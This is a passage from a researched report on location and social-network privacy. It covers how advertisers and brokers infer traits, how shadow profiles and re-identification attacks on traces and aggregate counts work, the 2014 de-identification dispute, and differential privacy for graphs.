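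Auctions were still a source of location data in 2026. App developers often earn money by adding ready-made advertising software. Cohen and Budington (2026), in *Developers*, a report for the EFF, identified several such packages whose makers publicly acknowledge that they collect and share users' locations by default if the app has permission to use them. A user might share their location with a weather app to get a forecast, and the advertising software can then pass it on unless the developer has changed the setting. EFF (2026) states that some of these packages automatically feed locations into the systems that brokers use to track people. Advertisers are not the only buyers, and Collins (2026), in *Are your Android apps secretly sharing your location with advertisers?*, reports that such data has also reached the military and prompted police operations.

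Thompson and Warzel explain that companies use the phone's advertising identifier to combine location trails with names, home addresses, emails and phone numbers, so buyers may not need to infer someone's identity from their home and workplace. The Swiss experiment did not include this method, so its results provide little evidence of what a buyer with access to these linked records could do.

Advertisers can also act on a trace without knowing the person's name, since the identifier is enough to show an advertisement on the right phone. Chris McQueen, the leukemia patient in San Diego, still received advertisements for fake cures a year and a half after finishing treatment, according to Scaturro. The main US law on medical privacy, HIPAA, does not cover the location data from a patient's phone, even inside a hospital. The timing of the advertisements does not prove that location data caused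 them. Advertisers could also have inferred his illness from web searches, purchases or membership of an online patients' group, and a patient has no way to find out which source they used.

Brokers' files give firmer evidence that they infer people's health, though not always from locations. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) describes the records consumers received when they requested them from a major data broker. The records included how overweight the consumers were, how much they drank, and how likely they were to get a mammogram.

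Advertising groups defended the trade to Scaturro, saying that targeted advertisements save consumers time and pay for free apps. Brookings criticised an earlier New York Times article on phone tracking for leaving out the benefits of location data. These are reasons to allow some uses of the data, but they are not evidence that it cannot identify people.

F. Mario Trujillo, a lawyer at the EFF, says brokers and advertisers also argue that location data itself is not sensitive. He replies that collecting it comprehensively reveals sensitive things. That is true of most places, since one visit to a church hall could have many explanations, but a visit every Tuesday evening suggests a regular commitment. At a place with only one purpose, such as an abortion or methadone clinic, even a single visit may reveal something sensitive.

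## What can be learned about people who disclosed nothing?

Other people's disclosures can reveal things about someone who disclosed nothing, such as their probable home city, gender or partner. These are guesses, and for rare traits most of them can be wrong. In studies of the social networks Friendster and Twitter, data from existing members improved guesses about people who had not yet joined. Refusing to share data therefore protects people only partly, and asking each person separately for permission cannot solve the problem.

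### From friends' traits to a probability

Suppose 10% of people have some trait. Because of homophily, 30% of the friends of people with the trait share it, compared with 8% of other people's friends. Ema has never said whether she has the trait, but three of her ten friends say they have it.

Before looking at her friends, the odds that Ema has the trait are 1 to 9. Each friend with the trait multiplies these odds by 0.30/0.08, or 3.75, and each friend without it multiplies them by 0.70/0.92, or about 0.76. This gives

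odds = (1/9) × (0.30/0.08)³ × (0.70/0.92)⁷ ≈ 0.87

Odds of 0.87 to 1 correspond to a probability of 46%. With two such friends the probability would be 15%, and with four it would be 81%.

Multiplying the evidence in this way assumes that friends are independent, meaning that once we know whether Ema has the trait, knowing whether one friend has it doesn't help us predict whether another does. But a person's friends often know and resemble each other. If ten overlapping friends provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability that Ema has the trait falls from 46% to 24%. In an extreme case, the three friends with the trait are siblings who always either all have it or all lack it. They then count as one piece of evidence against the seven friends without it, and the probability is about 6%, lower than before we looked at Ema's friends.

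### Hidden profile fields

Zheleva and Getoor tested such guesses on real profiles in *To Join or Not to Join* (2009). They hid one attribute for a random half of users, then tried to recover it from the visible profiles, social ties and group memberships. The table shows how often each method was right. The baseline always guesses the most common answer.

| Method | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
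|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Most common answer among friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Classifier trained on ties | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Classifier trained on groups | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

The Flickr sample had 9,179 users from 55 countries. The Facebook sample covered 1,598 first-year students at a small college, of whom 965 had stated their political views. It had no data on groups, so Zheleva and Getoor used favourite books, films and music instead.

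Counting friends' countries barely beat the baseline on Flickr because homophily was low, with only 23.5% of ties connecting people from the same country. The trained classifier did better because it treats each possible friend as a separate clue. A tie to one particular photographer might be typical of Brazilians even if the photographer is not Brazilian. *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2018) describes a related pattern, in which a person's friends resemble one another without resembling that person.

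Groups revealed most when their members had a lot in common. With only these groups, Zheleva and Getoor could guess the country of about half the Flickr users with hidden profiles, and 83.6% of these guesses were right. One user claimed to be from all over the world but belonged to a group named after a Mexican magazine. The attack stopped working if users with hidden profiles stayed out of groups whose members had a lot in common. Political views were much harder to guess, and no method clearly beat the baseline.

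Mislove and colleagues (2010) asked what share of users must disclose an attribute before a platform can infer it for the others. They reported high accuracy for some attributes when only 20% of users had disclosed them. MediaShift's *On Facebook and Online, Privacy Is Only an Illusion* (2011) cited a Northeastern University study of this question to claim that private profiles arguably do not exist. The results for political views suggest that this claim is overstated.

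### Why rare traits produce so many false guesses

For a class at MIT, Jernigan and Mistree (2009) tried to infer men's sexual orientation from the share of their Facebook friends who said they were gay men. They used 4,080 profiles from the university's network. According to FlowingData, gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. Their program misclassified 17% of gay men and 22% of straight men in the test data.

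The two error rates are similar, but they produce very different numbers of mistakes. *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* (Lafsky, 2009) gives the sample as 1,544 straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual men. At these error rates, the program would correctly label about 27 of the gay men and wrongly label about 340 of the straight men, so only about 7% of the men it labelled gay would actually be gay. In a sample with equal numbers of gay and straight men, the figure would be 79%, so results from balanced samples overstate how well a program can find people with a rare trait. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because calling every man straight would be right for 98% of the gay and straight men in the sample but would identify none of the gay men.

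The proportion of gay men may have been higher among those who left the field blank, which would make the guesses about them more reliable. However, the students could not check all of their predictions.

A program can make fewer false guesses by labelling only the clearest cases. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) hid the sexual orientation of some Friendster members and tried to recover it from the people up to three steps away in the network. Lesbian women made up 2% of the members they tested. In the best case, about 60% of the women the program labelled lesbian were lesbian, but it found only 2% to 4% of all lesbian women, so the risk was high for only a few.

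People who disclose a trait may also differ from people who keep it private. The review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal* describes a test of this by Cohen and Ruths, who inferred Americans' political orientation from their tweets. Their program was right for 91% of politicians, 84% of users who stated their orientation and 68% of users who mentioned politics but never stated their orientation. Accuracy for the last group fell to 11% when they trained the program on politicians. The test used people's own words, but inference from friends could have the same problem, since researchers usually learn the patterns from people who disclose.

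### People who had not joined

A social-network company can also hold data about people who never opened an account. When members upload their address books to find friends, they give the company the names, phone numbers and email addresses of outsiders. If several members list the same outsider, the company knows some of that person's ties and can use them to infer more about the person.

Friendster's account numbers show the order in which people joined, so researchers can test this by treating early members as the platform and later members as outsiders. They then check their guesses against the profiles that the outsiders later created. Sarigol and colleagues did this with 3.4 million public profiles. In one test, 60% of people had joined and 90% of those had shared their contacts. The program sorted outsiders into six groups by gender and orientation, and was right for 52% of those with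 at least one friend on the platform. The result is modest because heterosexual men alone made up more than 40% of the people who stated an orientation.

In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) extended the test to relationship status, using only basic public information. Predictions about outsiders improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each factor strengthened the other's effect. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, the study shows that platforms could build such profiles but does not show that they do.

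Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, then tested the idea on a platform that was still active. They predicted that each person lived in the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its phone app. They took use of the app as a sign that these friends had shared their contacts. The predictions were right for 32% of people and had a median error of 68.7 km. Predictions based on randomly chosen users had a median error of 6,309 km, but this is a weak baseline because random users could live anywhere in the world.

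Members' contacts can reveal ties between two non-members. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) combined friendships among Facebook members with simulations of who had joined and who had shared their email contacts. They could infer a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members who were both contacts of the same member.

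Some evidence suggests that platforms keep such data. Garcia reports in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that a bug in 2013 revealed private information about 6 million Facebook users. Sarigol and colleagues report that this information included phone numbers and email addresses that Facebook had apparently gathered from other users' contact lists. The people affected had accounts, so the bug does not show what Facebook held about people without accounts.

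### What friends' posts reveal about a person's own

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked how well posts by a person's contacts could replace the person's own posts in predicting what that person writes. They collected 30.9 million tweets from 927 users and the 15 accounts that each user mentioned most. For each user, they measured the length of word sequences that had already appeared in earlier posts, either the user's own or those of the contacts. Longer repeated sequences mean more predictable text, so they used these lengths to calculate the highest share of next words that any program could guess correctly.

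A user's own earlier posts gave an accuracy limit of about 53%, and the posts of eight or nine contacts did equally well. When Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to many more contacts, the limit was 61% from the contacts alone and 64% with the user's posts included. These last two limits are the basis for their widely repeated finding that 95% of the achievable accuracy is available without the person's own data.

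Much of the predictability behind the 95% figure comes from ordinary English and from news that everyone discusses. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts with strangers, or with random tweets from the same hours, the limit on accuracy was still 51%, about ten percentage points lower than with real contacts. By the calculation that produced the 95%, strangers' posts provide 80% of the achievable accuracy. All these figures are upper limits, since no program made any predictions. They concern guessing someone's next word, not discovering their religion or politics. Contacts might also write differently if the person had really left the platform.

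### From places to ties, and from ties to a partner

Location data can reveal ties because friends go to places together. In the Flickr study by Crandall and colleagues (2010), a few coincidences in place and time were strong evidence of a tie, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that one pair of users in 10,000 are friends, and that friends are 20 times as likely as strangers to turn up at the same place and time. One coincidence raises the probability of a friendship to only 0.2%, but three independent coincidences multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the probability to 44%. Independence matters because two strangers who take the same train to work will coincide every day, so meetings in several unrelated places are much better evidence than repeated meetings in one.

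The pattern of ties can reveal what kind of relationship two people have. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner. They hid each partner's identity and tried to pick the partner out from the user's friends, using only the ties between those friends.

Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends correctly identified the user's partner 24.7% of the time. This method often picks a colleague or classmate, since people in an office or a school year tend to share many contacts. A partner is more likely to know people from every part of someone's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore counted the pairs of mutual friends who are not linked to each other and have no other contact in common within the user's network. They divided this count, which they call dispersion, by the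 number of mutual friends.

Suppose Dev shares 20 friends with a colleague, and all 20 know each other, so the dispersion is zero. Dev and his wife share only 12 friends: four colleagues, four relatives and four old classmates. If the three groups have no contact, there are 48 unconnected pairs, and the score is 48/12 = 4. The method correctly picks his wife, although he shares fewer friends with her.

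A refined version of this measure correctly identified the partner for 50.6% of users, and for 60.7% of married users. A random guess would be right at most 2% of the time, because everyone in the study had at least 50 friends. Adding data on messages, photographs and profile views raised the overall figure to 70.5%.

These results apply to people already known to have a partner. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to predict from someone's ties whether that person was in a relationship, they were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always guessing the more common answer. Single people also have siblings and close friends who know people from several parts of their lives.

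Platforms use inferred ties to recommend contacts, and these recommendations can expose people. Gizmodo describes a pornography performer who kept a private Facebook account under her legal name. Facebook recommended that account to her fans, some of whom harassed her and tried to find her family. She eventually deleted it. She does not know how Facebook connected her two identities, so the case is evidence of the harm but not of any particular method.

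### Why individual permission is not enough

In the Cambridge Analytica case, one person's permission exposed the data of many others. Facebook's rules at the time let a personality quiz app collect the profiles of its users' friends. Fewer than one in 250 of the people affected had installed the app, and the rest had not agreed to share their data with it.

Facebook could prevent this kind of direct collection by blocking access to friends' profiles, but an app could still use what its own users disclose to guess their friends' traits. Hiding one's own list of friends doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Zheleva and Getoor point out, an observer can often reconstruct the list from friends who leave theirs public.

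Even if very few people share their data, someone with many contacts probably knows one who does. If each of Ema's 200 contacts has a 1% chance of uploading an address book, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. She has no say in their decisions. Sarigol and colleagues report that when journalists asked Facebook about data from contact lists, company officials said that collecting it was not a privacy breach because members had submitted it voluntarily. But the people in the lists had not submitted the data themselves.

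Other people's disclosures also expose some groups more than others. In Sarigol and colleagues' test on Friendster members, as more members disclosed their orientation, the program's advantage over chance grew 12 times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men.

If everyone described in the data had to give permission, one objecting contact could stop Ana from sharing her own call log, and a researcher would need the agreement of people who could be identified only from the log. Garcia contrasts proposals to give each user more transparency and control with collective solutions, such as international data cooperatives. A cooperative could negotiate on behalf of its members, but it would still have to decide how to treat data about people who had not joined. Limits on what a company may infer about people, and on how it may use those inferences, would protect them regardless of which of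 their friends had agreed.

### Is a guess a breach of privacy?

One can object that learning a general pattern is different from breaching someone's record. Suppose a survey of volunteers produced the two rates in Ema's example, 30% and 8%. Those rates would be the same even if Ema had never appeared in any dataset, so deleting her record would not protect her. A rule against learning such patterns would also prohibit much of social science.

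This is a good defence of publishing the two rates, but the guess about Ema also requires a list of her friends and their traits, which is information about her in particular. A company can study homophily without calculating a probability for each person, and it can refuse to sell or act on such probabilities.

A better objection is that many inferences are weak, but weak inferences can still do harm. A 46% chance is poor evidence that Ema has the trait, yet it may be enough for an advertiser or for someone drawing up a shortlist of people to investigate. At the error rates in the MIT project, being labelled gay would raise the probability that a man was gay from 2% to 7%.

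A wrong guess can also cause harm. The Advocate (2009) connected the MIT project with the risks of exposure, including being fired or cut off by one's parents. About 340 of the 367 men labelled gay would be straight, but a parent or employer who believes the label may react as if it were true. Kevin Bankston, then a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned in an article reposted on The Mail Archive that a list of friends may lead people to make incorrect assumptions. Such mistakes are hard to correct because the person's own profile may contain nothing false, and the evidence for the guess is in other people's profiles.

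## Do blurring, added noise and aggregation protect people?

Blurring, added noise and aggregation make attacks harder, but none reliably protects people when the data is detailed. Each works against an attacker with limited knowledge but can fail against one who knows more. Even counts of people in each place can reveal whether a particular person was included and, when conditions favour the attacker, where individuals went. Changes large enough to prevent this usually make the data much less useful.

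### Making people in a graph look alike

k-anonymity aims to hide each person among at least k people whom the attacker cannot tell apart. For graphs, the simplest version assumes an attacker who knows only how many ties the target has (the target's degree). *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs* (Liu and Terzi, 2008) calls a graph k-degree anonymous if every node has the same degree as at least k − 1 others.

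In the six-person graph, only Ana has three ties and only Farid has one. Adding a false tie between Ben and Farid would leave two people with three ties (Ana and Ben) and four with two, which would make the graph 2-degree anonymous. But a colleague who knows that Chloe's two contacts talk with each other can still find her, because she is the only person with two ties whose contacts are tied to each other.

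Stronger versions require each person's whole neighbourhood, meaning their contacts and the ties among those contacts, to match that of k − 1 others. The strongest require the entire graph to be symmetrical. A false tie between Dev and Farid happens to achieve this, because it turns the graph into two triangles joined by the tie between Ana and Dev. Each node then has a double in the other triangle, and even someone who knew every tie could not tell the two apart. A large network would need many false ties, because few people's surroundings match beyond their immediate contacts, and even in this small graph one false tie doubled the number of triangles.

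Look-alikes can still share a secret, as with the debt-advice line. A publisher can require each group of look-alikes to contain different answers, but if nine of the ten people in a group called the line, a colleague can be 90% sure that any one of them did. Links between people can be exposed in the same way. In the original graph, Ben's and Chloe's nodes are indistinguishable but linked, so anyone who has worked out that the two nodes belong to Ben and Chloe learns that they talk with each other, even without knowing which node is whose.

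Another defence is to delete some ties at random and add the same number of false ones. Matching algorithms tolerate a lot of this noise. If a company replaces 10% of the ties, 82% of the ties that appear in either the true or the published graph still appear in both (90 of every 110). To reduce this overlap to 15%, which is still more than the attack on Flickr and Twitter needed, the company would have to replace 74% of the ties. The comparison is rough, because random errors differ from the real differences between two networks, and an attacker's graph is usually incomplete too.

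Much less noise is enough to harm research. A triangle survives only if all three of its ties do, so replacing 10% of the ties destroys 27% of the triangles, and replacing 74% destroys 98%. False ties between random people also tend to look suspicious, because the two people have no contacts in common.

### Blurring, deleting and swapping parts of a trace

A publisher can make traces k-anonymous by giving places and times less precisely until each trace matches at least k − 1 others. This takes a lot of blurring, because unicity falls slowly as precision falls. Take the five traces in the section on unicity, each with a tower at 8:00, 9:00 and 18:00. If every trace has to match at least one other, the phone company can do no better than this:

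| Traces | 8:00 | 9:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Tower 12 | Tower 23 or 40 | Tower 7 or 31 |
| D and E | Tower 5 | Tower 23 or 40 | Tower 7 or 31 |

Only five of the 15 points are still exact. Two other groupings do equally well, keeping the 9:00 or 18:00 points exact instead. The company could also delete the ten imprecise points (suppression), but that would lose even more information. Real traces can have hundreds of points, and everyone in a group has to match on all of them. The table still reveals that D was near tower 5 at 8:00, because E was there too.

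Swapping keeps every point exact but breaks the connections between points. B and D were both at tower 40 at 9:00, so the company can exchange the rest of their days. An attacker who saw B's owner at tower 12 at 8:00 and at tower 31 at 18:00 then finds no trace that fits. The number of phones at each tower stays correct, and so does the number that went from tower 40 to tower 31. But the file now shows the wrong evening for two people, which can mislead anyone studying how far from home people spend their evenings. Swapping does little for people who rarely cross paths with others, and an attacker whose points all fall between two swaps can still single out that part of a trace.

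### Recovering journeys from published counts

Many companies publish only counts, such as how many phones were near each tower in each half-hour, instead of individual traces. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Tu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program can sometimes turn such counts back into individual journeys without any other information. This works because a person's next location is usually close to their last, and because one person's days resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's.

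At night, the program assumes that people stay where they are. During the day, it assumes that they keep moving at the same speed in the same direction:

predicted next place = current place + (current place − previous place)

Suppose two people are travelling along one road. One has gone from kilometre 2 to kilometre 4, so the program predicts that this person will be at kilometre 6 next. The other has gone from kilometre 10 to kilometre 9, so the program predicts kilometre 8. If the next counts show one person at kilometre 5 and one at kilometre 8, the program assigns the first traveller to kilometre 5 and the second to kilometre 8, because the total error is then one kilometre instead of five. The program solves the same assignment problem for everyone at once.

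This produces a separate track for each person on each day. To join the days, the program compares how two tracks divide their time among towers:

difference = H(both days combined) − average of H(day 1) and H(day 2)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely the time is spread. The difference is zero if both days divide the time in the same way, and one if they have no tower in common. The program links the days to minimize the total difference.

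Xu and colleagues tested this on 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator over one week and on 15,500 users of an app over two weeks. The program correctly recovered 73% of the points in the tracks of the operator's customers and 91% in those of the app's users. The recovered tracks had no names, but more than 95% of them could be singled out by their two most visited places.

The 91% accuracy for app users is less impressive than it looks, because they spent 76% of their time at one tower. A program that found only that tower for each person would be right about three quarters of the time. The operator's customers spent 36% of their time at one tower, but the 73% accuracy for them may be too high. A separate test of group size found an accuracy of only around 50% for 100,000 people, compared with 99% for 1,000.

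Blurring the counts did not stop the recovery of individual tracks. When Xu and colleagues merged the operator's antenna areas into districts with about 100 base stations each, accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, because people move between districts less often. The tracks did become less distinctive: the top two places singled out 62% of them, down from 95%. Lengthening the time slots from half an hour to three hours did not make the tracks less distinctive.

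In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) could not obtain the commercial data, so they rebuilt the program and tested it on public data. It got at most 41% of the points right. An improved version that also learns which places tend to follow each other got 54% right for a group of 37 people in Beijing and 32% for 197 taxis in Porto. They concluded that the original figures probably overstate the risk in practice. Their figures are also uncertain, because they had to shift the Beijing tracks in time to make them overlap and filled gaps by assuming that nobody had moved.

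The attack needs counts that cover exactly the same people at every moment, which is rare outside experiments, since phones switch off and travellers leave the area. It also works poorly for people who move around at night or often change direction. If two people are near the same tower at the same time, an attacker cannot tell from the counts alone which of them then went where.

### Was a particular person counted?

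Membership inference is a more modest attack, but it can do serious harm if the counts describe the movements of, for example, Alzheimer's patients. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) tested it on 10,000 of the most frequently used travel cards in London and on 534 taxis in San Francisco in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*. They trained a program on counts for many groups, half of which included the target, and then used it to predict whether new counts included the target. The table gives the average AUC for the London travellers, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors.

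| What the attacker knows | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of 1,100 people that week, including the target | 0.83 | Near chance | Not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and which of them included the target | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for other groups, and which of them included the target | 0.78 | Near chance | Slightly above chance |

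The 0.99 for very large groups may reflect the program recognising the group instead of the person, because a group that keeps the same members produces similar counts every week. Taxis were harder to detect because they have no regular commute. Even when the groups stayed the same, the AUC for groups of 500 taxis was only 0.57.

One person can stand out in a large group because a month of movements affects many counts. Suppose the target made 100 visits, each to a different combination of place and hour, and on average one other group member was present each time. If people move independently, those 100 counts would total about 100 without the target, give or take 10, and about 200 with the target. If 100 others had been present each time, the total without the target would be about 10,000, give or take 100, and the target's 100 visits would be hard to notice.

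The attacker in the London study needed other people's movements or earlier counts. Guan, Guépin and colleagues removed this requirement in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024). Their program uses the published counts to estimate how people in the area typically move, generates artificial traces that match, and trains on them. For groups of 1,000 people, it reached an AUC of 0.99 on both phone records and Twitter locations. The older method did equally well on the same data, so the near-chance results for 1,000 Londoners do not show that groups of 1,000 are safe.

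Publishers often replace small counts with zero, or add enough random noise to hide any single visit. Neither method stopped the attack, which still had an AUC above 0.9 in common settings. With this noise, the AUC on the phone records was 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits. But groups of 1,000 are small compared with the counts that Canada's public health agency used during the pandemic, which covered millions of devices. The next section, on differential privacy, discusses how much noise would be enough.

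### Combining successive releases

Two releases that are each safe can be unsafe together. Suppose an app divides a street into cells of 100 metres and publishes, every minute, a stretch of ten cells that includes Ana's position. One minute it publishes cells 1 to 10, and the next minute cells 11 to 20. Each release alone leaves ten possible cells. But if Ana can walk at most one cell a minute, she must have been in cell 10 and then in cell 11.

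*Learning to Attack* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) presents a program that learns to guess people's true positions from published regions, without ever seeing a true position. It uses the regions of many people to estimate how they tend to move from cell to cell, favours guesses that would have produced regions like the published ones, and reads each sequence both forwards and backwards. With regions of at least ten cells, its average error was 204 metres for GPS tracks from Beijing, compared with 265 metres for random guesses within each region. For taxis in Porto, its average error was 360 metres, compared with 461 for random guesses. The largest error in each track was only about 5% smaller on average than with random guesses.

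But random guessing is a weak comparison. Cui and colleagues shifted each region so that its centre was two cells from the true position. An attacker who always guessed the centre would have been wrong by about 199 metres in Beijing and 298 metres in Porto, a smaller error than the learned attack's in both cities. The experiment confirms that successive regions leak information, but it is poor evidence that the learned attack exploits them well. A publisher can defeat the centre guess by using fixed areas, such as postal districts, but the deduction about Ana would still work.

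### Synthetic traces and graphs

A publisher can train a generator on real records and release only artificial ones. No synthetic trace belongs to a real person, so an attacker has no record to re-identify unless the generator has memorised parts of its training data. Cui and colleagues warn that trace generators may do this, citing work by Carlini and others, who extracted training examples from image generators. People with unusual journeys are probably most at risk, because the generator has few other examples of such routes to learn from.

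Synthetic graphs also involve a compromise between privacy and usefulness. A generator that preserves only how many ties each person has will produce far too few triangles in a large, sparse network. Each additional pattern it copies, such as communities or the surroundings of popular members, makes the graph more useful but also more like the original. A synthetic dataset is therefore not necessarily safe, and the publisher has to test it, for example with membership inference, or train the generator with a formal privacy guarantee.

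### The 2014 dispute

De-identification means removing or altering names and anything else that could identify people. In June 2014, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF defended it in *Setting the Record Straight*. They argued that commentators had exaggerated the research on re-identification, and that the risk is low if publishers de-identify data properly. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, replied that there was no evidence that de-identification works "either in theory or in practice".

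The dispute is partly about whether any known method effectively anonymises location data. Narayanan and Felten argued that none does. El Emam and Arbuckle (2014), in *De-Identification*, answered that sound methods exist but that too few publishers use them. Castro's side had already conceded much of Narayanan and Felten's point. They quote the June report as saying that mobility traces are "very difficult" to de-identify while keeping them useful, and ITIF's *Meet the New “De-Identification Deniers”* (2014) accepts that such data needs new methods. For detailed traces meant for many uses, the evidence since then favours Narayanan and Felten. A file made for one narrow purpose can be much less detailed and therefore much safer.

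The two sides also disagreed about the record of past attacks. *De-identification Protocols* (Cavoukian and El Emam, 2014) cites a review that found 14 known attacks, only two of them on properly de-identified data. In one of those two, the attackers correctly identified 0.013% of the records. This is some evidence that careful de-identification helps, but two cases are few, and the review could count only reported attacks. The result also may not apply to social graphs and mobility traces, which contain many more facts about each person than an ordinary table.

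Other disagreements depend on what kind of attacker one assumes. A researcher used news stories to identify 35 of 81 patients in hospital records from Washington State, a success rate of 43%. Cavoukian and El Emam divided the 35 by all 600,000 or so records in the file and got 0.0058%. Their calculation counts as safe every patient the researcher did not look for. It is of little use to a patient whose neighbour or employer is looking for them in particular. Narayanan and Felten thought their opponents ignored this kind of attacker.

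Different assumptions about the attacker also led to very different estimates of the re-identification risk for one set of insurance claims, which El Emam's team had de-identified for a public competition. The team estimated the risk at 0.84%, assuming among other things that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit and estimated a risk of up to 12.5%. El Emam and Arbuckle objected that this attacker would also have to know seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which most patients don't know themselves. Nobody identified a patient, so the data can't be used to determine which attacker was more realistic.

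Cavoukian and El Emam made a similar objection to the finding that four points single out 95% of phone users. They wrote that the study had identified nobody, and that collecting four points about each of 1.5 million people from public sources would be prohibitively difficult. Their objection is still fair for an attack on everyone at once, but it gives individuals less reassurance now that AI agents have identified Swiss volunteers by name from their home and workplace locations for about $5 each.

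Finally, the two sides meant different things by "works". Barth-Jones, quoted by IAPP, compared de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which are worthwhile even though they guarantee nothing. The comparison is reasonable for the risk on the day of release, but nobody can recall a published file to strengthen its protection the way a homeowner can replace a lock. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) point out in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* that such a file becomes easier to attack as methods improve and other datasets appear.

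### Keeping the data with its holder

Both sides accepted that data with many facts about each person may need restrictions on who can use it. The simplest restriction is a contract, and Cavoukian and El Emam recommend one that forbids researchers to identify anyone, restricts further sharing, and sets out the consequences of a breach. This can deter a university from breaking the terms, but it doesn't deter a thief who steals the university's copy of the data.

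Under a stricter arrangement, the data stays with its holder. Researchers send queries or programs, and the holder runs them and returns only the results. The holder can refuse a query, log who asked what, and close a loophole when someone discovers it, none of which is possible with a published file. This arrangement does not protect people from the holder or from someone who breaks into its systems.

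Aggregate answers can also reveal information about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many customers were near the hospital on Thursday afternoon, and the answer is 812. The researcher then asks for the count again, excluding customers who live near tower 12, work near tower 40 and spend Tuesday evenings near tower 7. If the answer is 811 and only Ana fits that description, the researcher has learned that she was there. A rule against answering questions about small groups would not help, because both groups are large. Adding random noise to each answer can hide a difference of one, but a researcher who is allowed to ask the same question many times can average the noise away.

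## What does differential privacy guarantee when people's records are linked?

Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would have been almost as likely if one unit of the data had been missing or different. That unit can be a single friendship, a day of someone's movements or everything about a person. A guarantee for a small unit may protect the whole person only weakly. No version stops an observer from drawing conclusions about someone from the records of friends and relatives.

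### How the definition works

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, lets a data holder calculate how much noise it must add to each answer and how much protection is left after many answers.

It is a property of the method that produces the results, such as counting people and adding random noise. Call the method M, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one unit of data. The method is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible results,

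P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely a result can be with one dataset than with its neighbour. The factor is at most about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, 2.7 if ε is 1, and 148 if ε is 5. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two datasets are equally likely. After seeing the result, the observer can be at most about 73% sure which one is real if ε is 1, but up to 99.3% sure if ε is 5.

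The epsilons of successive results add up, so ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. Many systems use a looser version of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the factor.

### Hiding one tie or one person

For graphs, the unit of privacy is usually an edge or a node. Neighbouring graphs differ in one tie under edge-level privacy, and in one person and all of that person's ties under node-level privacy.

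The standard way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) gives the scale of this noise as Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one unit of data can change the result. The size of the noise exceeds three times its scale only about 5% of the time. Suppose a company uses an ε of 1 to publish the number of ties in a network of 10,000 people, and the true number is 50,000.

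| Unit | Sensitivity | Noise scale | Error, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | 1 | Below 3 |
| One node, in any graph | 9,999 | 9,999 | Below about 30,000 |
| One node, if nobody has more than 50 ties | 50 | 50 | Below 150 |

Node-level noise ruins the count because it must be large enough to hide even a person tied to all 9,999 others. *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models* (2026) calls this growth in sensitivity the main obstacle to analysing graphs privately. If each person's ties are capped at 50, the error is usually below 0.3%.

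But the company cannot assume that nobody has more than 50 ties, because the guarantee must hold for every possible graph and real networks nearly always contain a few hubs or bots. It could delete ties until nobody has more than 50, though adding one person can then change which ties it deletes throughout the network.

A cap of one tie per customer shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 phone customers form a chain, in which each talks only with the customers before and after. Customers 1 and 2 talk for an hour, 2 and 3 for a minute, 3 and 4 for an hour, and so on. A program that works along the chain from the front and keeps every tie that fits under the cap will keep the 500 hour-long ties, a total of 30,000 minutes. Now a new customer joins at the front and talks with customer 1 for a minute. The program keeps that tie, so it must drop the one between 1 and 2, which lets it keep the one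 between 2 and 3. This continues down the chain until only one-minute ties remain. The total falls to 500 minutes, so noise meant to hide a single hour-long tie would not hide the newcomer.

*Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) offers two remedies. For totals such as call minutes, the program processes the largest values first. In the example, it would keep the same 500 ties with or without the newcomer. For other calculations, it gives each person a random cap slightly above the intended one, which largely confines the newcomer's effect to their direct contacts. The higher cap requires more noise. An earlier method gave no answer if too many people exceeded the cap.

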